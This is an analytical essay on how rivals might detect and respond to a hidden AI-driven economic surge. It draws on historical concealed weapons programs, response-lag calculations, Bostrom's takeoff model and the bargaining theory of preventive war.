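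A hidden intelligence explosion would still leave some clues. It would need many chips, and rivals can see the largest data centers that hold them. A developer might also stop releasing its best models, though it could do that for safety or cost reasons too. Turning better AI into military power would take further steps, some of them visible, but hacking would require few new factories for rivals to see.

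The meaning of a visible boom depends on whether it comes before or after a decisive AI advantage. Pruet and colleagues compare a world in which AI's advantages grow gradually with computing and other resources to one in which they arrive abruptly. In the gradual case, a state that is behind has little reason to attack, since it can live with the outcome of waiting. In the abrupt case it has a much stronger reason, because waiting might leave it worse off than a war would. A rival that saw robot factories multiplying would not know which case it was in. The factories might be the start of a long, gradual rise, or the first visible product of AI that had already given their owner a decisive strategic advantage.

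## Industrial and weapons buildups hidden in civilian economies

Several governments have hidden large weapons programs inside civilian industry, some for decades. Their rivals had much the same problem as a country watching an AI boom, because they could see factories, laboratories or power lines but had to work out what these were for. Some of these governments were breaking treaties, which gave them more reason to hide than a country openly building robot factories would have.

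### An air force disguised as an airline

The Treaty of Versailles sharply limited Germany's armed forces in 1919. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) traces how the German air force evaded these limits over two decades. Anthony Fokker, a Dutch aircraft maker and private businessman, took some of the first steps by smuggling 120 fighters and 400 engines out of Germany. He left a few airframes behind for Allied inspectors to find. The inspectors made more than 800 visits in six weeks of 1924, but many sites had advance warning, and a liaison office in the German defense ministry obstructed the inspectors at every opportunity.

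The most important work was in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors could not go. Germany and the Soviet Union made secret military agreements in 1922, and Korrell (2007) dates the formal agreement on a German flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, to April 1925. Officers nominally left the army before they went. Aircraft flew there disguised as mail planes, and according to HistoryNet, military goods traveled in boxes marked as farm machinery. In Germany, the ministry placed 120 former military pilots in the state airline, Lufthansa, and in "advertising squadrons". It raised the money by asking legislators for more than it needed for items such as parts and labor, then diverting the excess.

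Much of the cover was genuine civilian activity. Germany persuaded the Allies to allow planes for mail, advertising and sport, and from 1926 it could build fast aircraft for air shows. It then based planes it tested at Lipetsk on those designs. Later, the Heinkel He 111 carried ten passengers for Lufthansa, with a smoking lounge in the space its designers had set aside for a bomb bay.

The German army's dealings in Russia became public in December 1926, when the Manchester Guardian reported on them and the politician Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in parliament. The Allied inspectors left in January 1927, concluding in their final report that Germany had never intended to disarm. The British and French governments apparently paid little attention. Gordon cites the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's suggestion that British officials kept their estimates of German aircraft low because higher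 ones would have obliged them to act.

After Hitler took power in 1933, arms spending became too large to hide in inflated requests for spare parts, so the government used a shell company called Mefo, which had capital of only one million reichsmarks. Arms makers drew bills on Mefo instead of being paid in cash, and the central bank was prepared to redeem them. By 1938 these bills totaled about 12 billion reichsmarks, which the government kept out of its published budget. According to Gordon, the public budget for 1936 showed about 340 million reichsmarks, while a secret budget that tracked real spending showed over three billion.

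Factories were harder to hide than spending. Britain's Industrial Intelligence Centre, which Desmond Morton ran from 1931, studied how foreign industries could convert to war production. Morton privately passed information to Winston Churchill, then out of office. In a March 1935 speech, excerpted in *Churchill warns of German rearmament* (1935), Churchill told Parliament that he could not get Germany's spending figures but that Dessau, home of the Junkers aircraft works, had gained 13,000 people in a year. By then the British government knew a good deal about German rearmament but was still unsure how strong Germany's air force was.

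That same month Hitler announced that Germany had an air force, and he and his officials began exaggerating its strength instead of hiding it. Officials repainted transport planes to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays. They showed off a fast bomber that engineers had built by hand and could not mass-produce at that quality. They also gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh a tour, and the British prime minister carried Lindbergh's alarming assessment to the Munich Conference in 1938. Gordon finds that the British went from underestimating German air power to overestimating it within months.

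### Germ weapons behind vaccines and animal feed

The Soviet Union hid a much larger program for much longer. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the military to develop modern biotechnology and created an organization called Biopreparat to help. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons. Biopreparat presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on biological weapons behind civilian cover, including some under the ministries of health and agriculture. A second edict, in 1974, promoted biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry, so the weapons work also had a real civilian program to hide within.

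In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Western experts argued about that explanation for years. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet program only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. A second defector followed in 1992. According to Zilinskas, the program was classified more highly than nuclear weapons, and even Biopreparat's managers knew little about decisions at the top.

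The United States had the opposite problem, since it could not convince the Soviets that it had ended its biological weapons program. President Nixon ended the program in 1969, and reporters watched the destruction of its stocks. In 1972 four Soviet officials visited a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and their leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling Soviet scientists that American universities and companies had taken over the weapons research. Senior intelligence officials probably knew this was false, but an ordinary Soviet planner had no way to check, because the suspected work would have looked like normal biology.

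Iraq hid the purpose of its Al Hakam germ weapons plant even from inspectors who went inside. Foreign contractors had helped build Iraq's main chemical weapons complex, which exposed its purpose, so Iraq built Al Hakam without them, in the desert southwest of Baghdad, between March and December 1988. Iraq ordered the equipment in the names of other agencies, according to UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a summary by the United Nations inspectors. Western intelligence missed the plant. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition bombed a baby milk factory that it suspected of making germ weapons, but did not bomb Al Hakam.

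After the war, Iraq declared Al Hakam as a future plant for making vaccines or single-cell protein (microbial protein for animal feed). The first inspectors, in September 1991, were suspicious of its air defenses, bunkers, widely separated buildings, hurried construction and weak business case. But laboratory samples came back negative, and the inspectors assumed the plant could not safely handle dangerous germs. Iraq Survey Group sources later said Iraq produced biological pesticide there until 1996 to justify keeping the equipment.

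Several details at Al Hakam fitted the cover story badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Al Hakam / Al Hakum*, drawing on inspection reports, describes costly air filters in the animal house that animals kept only for feeding would not need. When asked for the ventilation plans of another building, Iraq replied that it had lost the page. Richard Spertzel, who led the biological weapons inspectors, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The inspections maze* that real producers of single-cell protein scoff at fermenters under 100,000 liters, while those at Al Hakam held a few thousand. Other inspectors disagreed. CBW Events describes a 1994 inspection report that infuriated some of the team by concluding that the site could not be used to make biological weapons.

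Inspectors eventually exposed Iraq's germ weapons program by accounting for its imports of nutrients for growing bacteria. They found 22 tonnes still unused and about 20 tonnes missing, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. Iraq claimed that hospitals had used the missing nutrients for diagnosis, but the types and quantities were wrong for that. In July 1995, under pressure to explain the missing nutrients, Iraq admitted to making germ weapons at Al Hakam.

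Iraq's vaccine plant at Al Dawrah was even harder to identify as a weapons site. A foreign company had built it to make foot-and-mouth vaccine. In 1990 Iraq stopped the vaccine work, put up several brick walls and made botulinum toxin there instead. Inspectors visited repeatedly from 1991 and recognized that the plant could make weapons, but judged it legitimate because its original design looked unchanged. They did not learn of the toxin production until August 1995, when Iraq made further admissions after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the weapons program. According to UNMOVIC, none of the suspect sites that foreign governments had reported to the inspectors belonged to the program.

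### Power lines in a magazine photograph

Nuclear plants are easier to find than germ laboratories because they are larger and use far more electricity. In the 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much power Soviet atomic plants in the Urals consumed, since the output of a given kind of plant rises in proportion to its power supply. Its economists tried subtraction:

power used by atomic plants = power generated in the region − power used by everyone else

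Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how a colleague, Charles Reeves, solved the problem another way. In August 1958, Reeves noticed a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room of the Urals electricity network. A diagram of the whole system covered the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, but the pattern of lines was still visible.

Reeves first identified a hydroelectric plant near Perm, because one unusually long panel showed the same arrangement of transmission lines as an illustration of the plant in a Soviet trade journal. Other publications described where those lines led, so he could name the next substation and then its neighbors. He used symbols that seemed to stand for generators to check his work. One panel had eight and another five, the numbers that a British delegation had counted at two stations the year before.

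Reeves used distances to work out what the photograph had cut off. A Soviet anniversary book gave the length of a new power line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railway from the power station and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant, well short of Sverdlovsk. He counted the power lines into Verkh Neyvinsk and the generators supplying them, and calculated in April 1959 that the plant used 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent, about half as much as Oak Ridge used by then. Photographs from an American U-2 spy plane that July showed that the estimate was about 10 percent too high.

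The work took about eight months and drew on 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, along with balloon photographs and interviews with returned prisoners of war. It succeeded partly because the plant was so large. The CIA (1961) later estimated that the whole Urals area had about 6,500 megawatts of generating capacity available, so the plant was using the equivalent of nearly a sixth of it.

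The Soviets had tried to limit such clues from the beginning. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, quotes a 1945 letter in which the physicist Igor Kurchatov urged the government to put its first plutonium plant beside a lake. Lake water made cooling towers unnecessary, and these would have given off clouds of steam, especially in winter. The plants stood in closed cities that did not appear on any maps. By 1965, American intelligence had nevertheless found every Soviet center that made plutonium or enriched uranium. It apparently missed factories and institutes that did other weapons work, which were in ordinary cities and had no distinctive features.

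Knowing the power supply did not reveal how well the plant used it:

enriched uranium = electricity used × uranium enriched per unit of electricity

Analysts had a good estimate of how much electricity the Soviets used to enrich uranium, but a poor one of how efficiently they used it. Bukharin reports that in 1957, the year before Reeves saw the photograph, the Soviets had opened a pilot plant at Verkh Neyvinsk for centrifuges, which need far less power than the older enrichment plants. A full industrial plant followed there by 1964. That same year, American intelligence analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, partly because the older plants were so big. When an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet project patented the design in the West, Moscow kept quiet so as not to reveal its interest. It hid its industrial use of centrifuges for more than 30 years. Anyone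 who tries to judge an AI developer by its electricity use faces the same difficulty, because they may not know how efficient its algorithms are.

### Counting missiles from orbit

In 1960 the United States had to determine whether the Soviet Union was exaggerating its missile strength. Soviet propaganda had made a small force of intercontinental missiles look formidable. An American analyst later recalled in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960* that newspapers credited the Soviets with hundreds of launchers, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed missile gap an issue in that year's presidential election.

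The first successful Corona spy satellite photographed the Soviet Union in August 1960. Thirteen months later, the intelligence estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) lowered the estimated number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Censors have removed its references to sources, but Weapons and Warfare points to Corona flights in the summer of 1961 and to Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West.

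Even then, the analysts had good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the areas where the missiles were most likely to be. Two of the five confirmed or possible bases were in places they had not suspected, and many places they had suspected were empty. The top of their range allowed for bases they had missed. The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed and put the number at about 50. Showing that a country has few missiles takes much more coverage than finding some of them, because analysts have to rule out every place they have not seen.

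China's new missile silos were discovered faster, and by private researchers. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, identified 120 under construction near Yumen, in the northwestern desert. Work had begun in March 2020, about fifteen months before the researchers announced the find in late June 2021. They recognized the large shelters over the construction sites from a Chinese missile training area, where they had seen the same kind. The field covers about 700 square miles, whereas a typical high-resolution image covers 30. They found it with near-daily images from the company Planet, whose three-meter pixels were just sharp enough to show the shelters. Most of the construction took place after February 2021, and the researchers at first thought it had all started then because they had overlooked earlier work in older images.

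Bugos and Masterson (2021), in *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*, counted at least 250 new silos at up to three locations. Once researchers knew what to look for, they found the second field, near Hami, in July 2021, about four months after work there began. The US government may have known about both fields earlier. The head of US Strategic Command encouraged amateurs to keep looking, which The War Zone interpreted as a hint that there were more silos to find (*Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking For More Chinese Missile*).

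China offered little in the way of a cover story for the silo sites. It neither confirmed nor denied that they were for missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* (2021). A state-run newspaper passed on a suggestion that they might be foundations for wind turbines, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*. It was harder to tell how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis leaned toward thinking that China would move a smaller number of missiles among many silos, so that an attacker could not know which to hit, while Eveleth was neutral. In 2026 Asia Times put the number of missiles in the main fields at roughly 100, well under half the number of silos.

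### Size and purpose

The table gives the time from the start of each program until outsiders had good evidence of it. It includes the Manhattan Project, which stayed hidden from the public and Germany but not from the Soviets.

| Program and start | Cover | How outsiders learned | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| German air force, 1922 | Airline, flying school, bases abroad | Press and inspectors; later Germany's own announcement | 4 to 5 years; 13 to the announcement |
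| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Closed sites, code names | Soviet agents; the public after Hiroshima | Months for the Soviets; 3 years for the public; never for wartime Germany |
| Soviet enrichment at Verkh Neyvinsk, 1946 | Closed city absent from maps | Location suspected by 1958; power lines and a spy plane gave its size | 13 years to a good estimate of its power |
| Soviet centrifuges, 1957 | An enrichment plant already known abroad | Soviet secrecy eventually ended | More than 30 years |
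| Soviet intercontinental missiles, first tested 1957 | None; propaganda exaggerated the force | Satellites and a spy | 4 years to a realistic count |
| Biopreparat, 1971 | Civilian pharmaceuticals | A defector | 18 years |
| Al Hakam, 1988 | Animal feed and vaccines | Inspections and import records | 3½ years to suspicion; 7 to proof |
| Al Dawrah, 1990 | A working vaccine plant | Iraq's admission after a defection | 5 years |
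| Yumen silos, 2020 | Shelters over the holes | Commercial satellite images | 15 months |

Purpose appears far easier to hide than size, but comparing cases across the whole table exaggerates the difference, because the people who recently discovered the silos had daily satellite images that nobody had in 1971. Comparing size and purpose at a single site is fairer, and two sites support the same conclusion. At Verkh Neyvinsk, Reeves measured the power supply to within about 10 percent, but American intelligence completely missed the change to centrifuges. At Al Dawrah, the inspectors knew the building, its equipment and its capacity, but still mistook a weapons plant for a vaccine plant.

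The size of a buildup can also be hard to see. Before satellites existed, Germany hid the growth of its air force for years, and both Hitler and the Soviets later persuaded foreigners that their forces were larger than they were. A government could likewise make its AI industry look stronger by putting up impressive buildings with few chips inside.

Rivals learned the purpose of these programs from people more often than from photographs. Pasechnik's and Kamel's defections exposed work that nobody had recognized from outside, and Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project explained what the plants were making. German scientists returning from the Soviet Union gave the West much of its first information about the Soviet atomic program. An industrial buildup run mostly by AI and robots would employ far fewer people who could defect or talk, so its rivals might lose their best source of information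 about its purpose even as the buildings became easier to photograph.

A robot factory would also make excellent commercial sense, unlike Al Hakam, which inspectors came to suspect because it made no commercial sense as a source of animal feed. The vaccine plant at Al Dawrah is a closer comparison, because it was a genuine civilian facility until the government decided to use it for something else.

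### Programs that nobody discovered

A list of exposed programs leaves out any that stayed secret, so it makes detection look more reliable than it is. If half of all hidden programs came to light after an average of six years and the other half never did, the list would show an average detection time of six years and no failures to detect. The list also leaves out governments that gave up on a secret program because they expected rivals to notice, which would make detection look less reliable than it is.

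The problem is smaller for countries that were defeated or collapsed. Germany lost control of its archives when it lost the war, Iraq had to admit inspectors, and many Soviet scientists could talk after 1991. Historians have therefore had a chance to find programs that contemporary intelligence missed, as they did with the centrifuges. But the Russian military's files on biological weapons remain secret, according to Zilinskas, and countries that have neither lost a war nor collapsed have opened much less. Any large programs still missing from the record are more likely to have passed as ordinary industry than to have escaped notice altogether, because a site that uses a sixth of a region's electricity is hard to overlook, but one that appears to make vaccines raises little suspicion.

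## Time to detect and respond against time to double

Private researchers took fifteen months to find the missile silos at Yumen, most of which were still unfinished when found. In that time, an economy that doubled every year would have grown 2.4-fold. How far a delay sets a rival back therefore depends on how long it is compared with the leader's doubling time.

### Four stages of a response

A rival's response lag, L, is the time from the start of a surge until the rival's response takes effect. It has four parts:

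L = detection + interpretation + decision + execution

Syria's secret reactor at Al Kibar is a rare case where officials have described all four. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), Syria probably began building it in 2001 with North Korean help. By 2003 American intelligence judged that contacts between the two countries probably concerned nuclear work, but did not know where it was taking place. In 2005 new information pointed to a region of eastern Syria, and analysts searching satellite images found a large building near the Euphrates. Syria had hidden the reactor's outline behind thin outer walls and a false roof, and the building had no visible power supply or cooling system. Photographs of the interior confirmed in spring 2007 that the building was a reactor, and Israel bombed it on September 6. Detection took four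 or five years, interpretation another one or two, and decision and execution together about five months.

The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, said in 2008 that analysts would soon have recognized the Syrian reactor even without a foreign partner's report, because Syria laid cooling pipes to the river in spring 2007. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) reprints the account but is wary of it because it flatters the agency. Even if Hayden was right, the pipes appeared only months before the reactor could have started.

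Governments have moved much faster when the evidence was unmistakable. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, and an American plane picked up the fallout on September 3, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR*. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111, according to the National Security Archive. Scientists collected more air samples, two laboratories analyzed them, and officials consulted the British before President Truman announced the test on September 23. Deciding how to respond took longer, and NSC-68, the policy review that led to much higher military spending, did not reach Truman until the following April.

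In Cuba in 1962, the whole sequence from construction to blockade took less than two months. A spy plane photograph in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* shows no construction at San Cristobal on August 29. On September 19, American intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not risk putting nuclear weapons on the island, according to NGA's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Another flight photographed the missile sites on October 14, and analysts identified the missiles the next day. According to Atomic Archive's *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, President Kennedy convened his advisers on October 16, announced a naval blockade on October 22, and put it into effect two days later.

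The table uses these cases to set a range for each stage. It leaves out Al Kibar's detection time because a surge would involve far larger sites than one disguised building. The slow figure for execution comes from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study that gives build times of 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center and 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory. The last column shows one plausible way to reach a total of 18 months.

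| Stage | Quick case | Slow case | 18-month example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | At most 6½ weeks (Cuba) | 15 months (Yumen silos) | 6 months |
| Interpretation | 3 weeks (Soviet bomb test) | Up to 2 years (Al Kibar) | 6 months |
| Decision | 6 days (Cuba) | 6½ months (after the Soviet test) | 3 months |
| Execution | 2 days (blockade of Cuba) | 5½ years (a slow data center) | 3 months |

A rival that chose a blockade or an air strike could respond within about two and a half months if every stage went as quickly as in the best case, or within about four years if none did. A rival that instead built its own data centers would need about 18 months even if it noticed, understood and decided at record speed, unless it could build as fast as the owners of Colossus 2.

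### What the leader gains during the lag

Suppose the leader's output doubles every T years and the rival barely grows while it works out what to do. During the lag, the leader's output relative to the rival's multiplies by:

relative gain = 2^(L/T)

| Leader's doubling time | L = 3 months | L = 18 months | L = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 1.04 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
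| 1 year | 1.2 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 3 months | 2 | 64 | about 1 million |

These illustrative figures assume that the whole economy grows at the same pace from the first day, which would not happen in a real surge. A doubling time of thirty years is roughly today's pace, and one year is Binder's central estimate for a fully automated economy. No economy could keep doubling every three months for five years, so the last figure shows only that a five-year response would be useless at that pace.

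By the same formula, a rival must respond within about 0.58 × T, where T is the leader's doubling time, to act before the leader has gained 50 percent on it. That is more than 17 years at today's pace, 28 months if the leader doubles every four years, seven months if it doubles every year, and less than eight weeks if it doubles every three months.

If the doubling time is constant, a month of delay lets the leader grow by the same percentage in any of the four stages. The leader therefore grows most during the longest stage, and the doubling time determines how much. If the leader doubles every four years, it grows only 9 percent during six months of uncertainty about what its factories are for, but 2.6-fold during the five and a half years the rival takes to build a data center. Construction is the main problem at that speed. At a one-year doubling time, the leader grows 41 percent during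 the same six months, so slow detection and interpretation become serious problems even for a rival that could strike overnight. At a three-month doubling time, the leader grows fourfold in six months, and even six days of debate, as in 1962, would let it grow nearly 5 percent.

### If the rival starts growing too

If the rival began its own surge after 18 months and both then doubled every year, the leader would stay 2.8 times ahead.

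The ratio would increase if growth sped up with size. Suppose the doubling time starts at a year and halves after every three doublings, which is within the range that Forethought estimated. If the rival follows the same path 18 months later, the leader is 2.8 times ahead after three years, 8 times ahead after four and a half, and 23 times ahead after five and a quarter. The rival stays 18 months behind, but the leader grows by a larger factor in those 18 months as its doubling time shortens.

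Cheap copying would narrow the ratio. Sytsma's study models two competing blocs and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment and hardware. One parameter, λ, determines what happens to a technology gap when nothing else affects it:

ln(ratio after t years) = ln(starting ratio) × e^(λt)

Sytsma varies λ from −0.30, where imitation steadily shrinks the lead, to 0.50, where better AI speeds up the next round of AI research. A ratio of 2.8 would fall to 1.8 after two years at −0.30 and rise to 17 after two years at 0.50.

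Rivals might not be able to keep up by copying the leader. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* disputes the common view that trade, theft and coalitions would stop anyone from pulling far ahead. Spying and reverse engineering are limited by how fast people work. If the leader were advancing a hundred times faster than today and a rival needed a year to take apart one of its machines and learn to make it, the machine would by then be out of date by a century of progress at today's pace. This argument is much weaker if the rival has good AI of its own, because AI could speed up copying as well as invention.

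Sytsma also tested how late a rival can respond. In about half of 4,000 simulated runs, the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. Sytsma reran these cases with the follower restricting the leader's chips, supply chains and construction once the leader was five times richer. The strongest restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of the runs with it. When the follower acted earlier, the 12 percent rose to about 25 percent.

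The study concludes that the timing of a rival's response may matter more than its force. Its results support this better for self-improving AI than for slower growth. In the runs without self-improvement, the weakest version of the policy prevented only 30 percent of the hundredfold gaps, and acting sooner did little to improve the strongest version. The shares of runs are also poor guides to real odds, because Sytsma drew λ evenly from its range, which made the technology self-improving in about five of every eight runs.

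If the follower does not grow, a leader that starts at the same size and doubles every year reaches the study's trigger, five times the follower's size, after 28 months, so an 18-month response would come in time. If the leader doubles every three months, it reaches the trigger after seven months, and the same response would come too late.

### A slow start that hides the danger

A real surge would begin in a small part of the economy, so the first months of delay would set rivals back much less than the simple formula implies. Suppose an automated sector starts at 1 percent of the old economy's size and doubles every year, while the old economy stays the same size. The table shows how much the leader's total output grows during an 18-month lag, depending on when the lag begins.

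| Lag begins in year | Automated share of output | Growth during the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 7% | 14% |
| 5 | 24% | 44% |
| 7 | 56% | 103% |
| 10 | 91% | 167% |

A rival that started preparing in year zero would lose almost nothing by taking 18 months, but it would have almost no evidence to act on. By year seven nobody could mistake the growth for an ordinary boom, but the leader would double in the same 18 months. Publication delays make a timely response harder, because statistics a year or more old would show the automated sector at half its current size or less.

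Total output may also be the wrong measure. If the automated sector can make weapons, its own output grows 2.8-fold every 18 months from the beginning. It starts from a low base, but a rival comparing arsenals would have less time to respond than one comparing economies.

### Bostrom on speed and lags

Nick Bostrom worked through a similar comparison for the intelligence explosion in the 2014 book Superintelligence. Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to AI far beyond all of humanity's combined abilities a takeoff, and describes its speed with a simple relation:

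rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the point where the AI begins to contribute more optimization power than everyone else combined the crossover. In one of his examples, the system doubles in capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times more capable. A rival that noticed the crossover on the day it happened but took 18 months to respond would act just as the system completed that thousandfold gain.

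The speed of a takeoff determines which responses are possible. If the takeoff lasts decades, governments can train experts, negotiate treaties and build ways to enforce them. If it lasts months or years, they can use only the institutions they already have. If it lasts days, they can rely only on earlier preparations, although an outsider that believed a project was close to success might still intervene before the takeoff began. Most estimates for an industrial explosion are in the range of months or years.

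Bostrom then asks how far apart competitors usually are. For six technologies that the superpowers considered strategic, the second country followed the first after about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. At today's pace of growth, a 49-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 10 percent in output. If output doubled every year, the same lag would correspond to a factor of 17.

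These gaps probably understate how long a surprised rival would need. The Soviet Union was already working on a bomb when the United States tested one, and both countries were developing satellites well before either launched one. Because these projects ran in parallel, the gaps leave out the time before the second project starts, which a response lag includes.

A short gap can also be decisive if growth speeds up. In another of Bostrom's examples, two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to reach the crossover and three more to complete the takeoff. The leader finishes three months before its competitor reaches the crossover.

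Paul Christiano counters in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, that new technologies usually spread because their owners profit from selling them, and that a small group that keeps one to itself does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. This is a strong objection to the idea of a single laboratory taking over, but it matters less for a large country. A country that began with a quarter of world output would only have to triple its output to match the rest of the world, if the rest did not grow.

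### Whether AI would speed up the rivals

Rivals would have AI too, which could shorten some of their delays. It could search satellite images of a whole country every day, compare them with customs records, and test competing explanations for a new building much faster than the CIA's team did in 2007. If this cut interpretation from six months to one in the 18-month example, the leader's growth during the lag would fall from 2.8-fold to 2.1-fold with a one-year doubling time, and from 64-fold to about 20-fold with a three-month one.

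Faster analysis would help less where analysts are short of evidence. At Al Kibar, analysts had found the building by 2006 but could not identify it until they had photographs of the inside. In September 1949, scientists needed planes to collect more air samples before they could be sure that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. AI might suggest where to look next, but somebody would still have to recruit an agent, fly over a site or wait for a cloudless day. A leader could also use its AI to help mislead observers.

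Decisions may be the hardest stage to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even with superintelligent advisers, the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would limit good decision-making. It calculates that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if history had run ten times faster. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the crisis, thought that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Even if an AI adviser drafts a plan in a minute, ministers must still trust it, allies must accept it and a legislature must fund it. In a negotiation, both governments must complete these steps, so an agreement has to wait for the slower one.

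AI would help rivals carry out some responses faster than others. AI agents might prepare a cyberattack in days, but concrete would still need time to set, and a rival without advanced robots would have to build its factories at the old speed. AI would therefore reduce the time needed for sabotage more than the time needed to catch up, at least until the rival had automated its own construction.

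A rival government could decide much faster if it agreed in advance what it would do if it saw certain signs. Sytsma recommends preparing options and ways of deciding quickly for this reason. At a doubling time of a few months, a rival might have no other way to respond in time. But it would also have less time to discover that an alarm was false, so it would be more likely to attack, or start an arms race, because it mistook a cloud computing service for an AI surge.

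## Why a visible shift in power can lead to war

A rival that detects a surge early can use the extra time to negotiate or to attack. Political scientists usually analyze that choice with the bargaining theory of war, which is about why two governments would fight when a deal could spare both of them the losses.

### Why a deal should usually be possible

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two players who have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, minus $20), and both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $65 and $35.

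More generally, let w be state A's chance of winning a war against state B, and let a and b be what the war would cost each of them, as a share of what they are fighting over. If neither minds risk, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share lies between:

w − a and w + b

This range exists even when one side is much stronger. The weaker state gets a worse deal, but both still avoid the losses of fighting. The result requires that a war have one true probability of victory, even if the states disagree about what it is. It also assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and can divide the stakes finely enough.

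Several familiar explanations of war are incomplete because they don't explain why states fight instead of reaching a deal. A state may expect to gain more from war than it loses, but a frightened opponent might concede the same gains without a fight. A shift in power is not a sufficient explanation either. A rising state has a strong reason to avoid an attack while it is still weak, so it should be willing to offer the declining state concessions to leave it alone.

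### Why deals fail

States may disagree about who would win. If both players in the $100 example were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no split could satisfy both. They could compare their forces to settle the disagreement, but each would gain from exaggerating its strength, so neither could trust the other's claims. Proving its strength can also weaken a state's military position. Fearon notes that Japan could not have shown Russia how it planned to win in 1904 without making the plan less likely to work.

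AI would probably make such disagreements worse because outsiders can see little of what it can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that its enemy had already broken into its networks. The online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* adds that a state with a new technology may be unable to use it on a small scale without teaching its rivals how to respond.

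Better information does not always prevent war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Powell therefore concentrates on the commitment problem, in which both sides understand the situation perfectly but one of them cannot commit to keeping a bargain. A rising state can promise to be generous when it is stronger, but by then nothing will force it to keep the promise. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks "because it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it expects no invasion.

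A third possibility is that the states are fighting over something they cannot divide, such as a decisive strategic advantage, which only one of them can hold. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, since states could in principle compensate the loser, take turns or draw lots. Powell goes further and argues that even when the prize is indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war. But here again, whoever lost the draw might not abide by the result.

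### A condition for preventive war

The commitment problem can be expressed as a condition for when a declining state will attack. The version below is equivalent to Fearon's but uses the declining state's chances of winning. It makes the following assumptions:

- Two states, one rising and one declining, each act as a single rational decision-maker. They divide benefits worth 1 in every period, forever, in any proportion.
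- Both value a benefit in the next period at d times the same benefit now, where d is less than 1. Neither minds risk.
- The declining state wins with probability p if it fights now and q if it fights in any later period. Both states know these numbers.
- The winner takes all the benefits from then on. War costs the declining state a single amount, c.
- In each period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights.
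- Nobody can enforce promises about later periods.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect:

p / (1 − d) − c

If it waits, the rising state will later offer it just enough to keep it from fighting, which is worth q / (1 − d) − c. The most the rising state can add is all of the benefits in the first period. The best peace available is therefore worth:

1 + d × [q / (1 − d) − c]

War follows if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) and rearranging gives:

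d(p − q) > (1 − d)(1 − p) + (1 − d)²c

The left side is what the declining state loses as its odds worsen. The right side is what it gains by waiting one period, during which it can have all the benefits for certain and put off the cost of a war.

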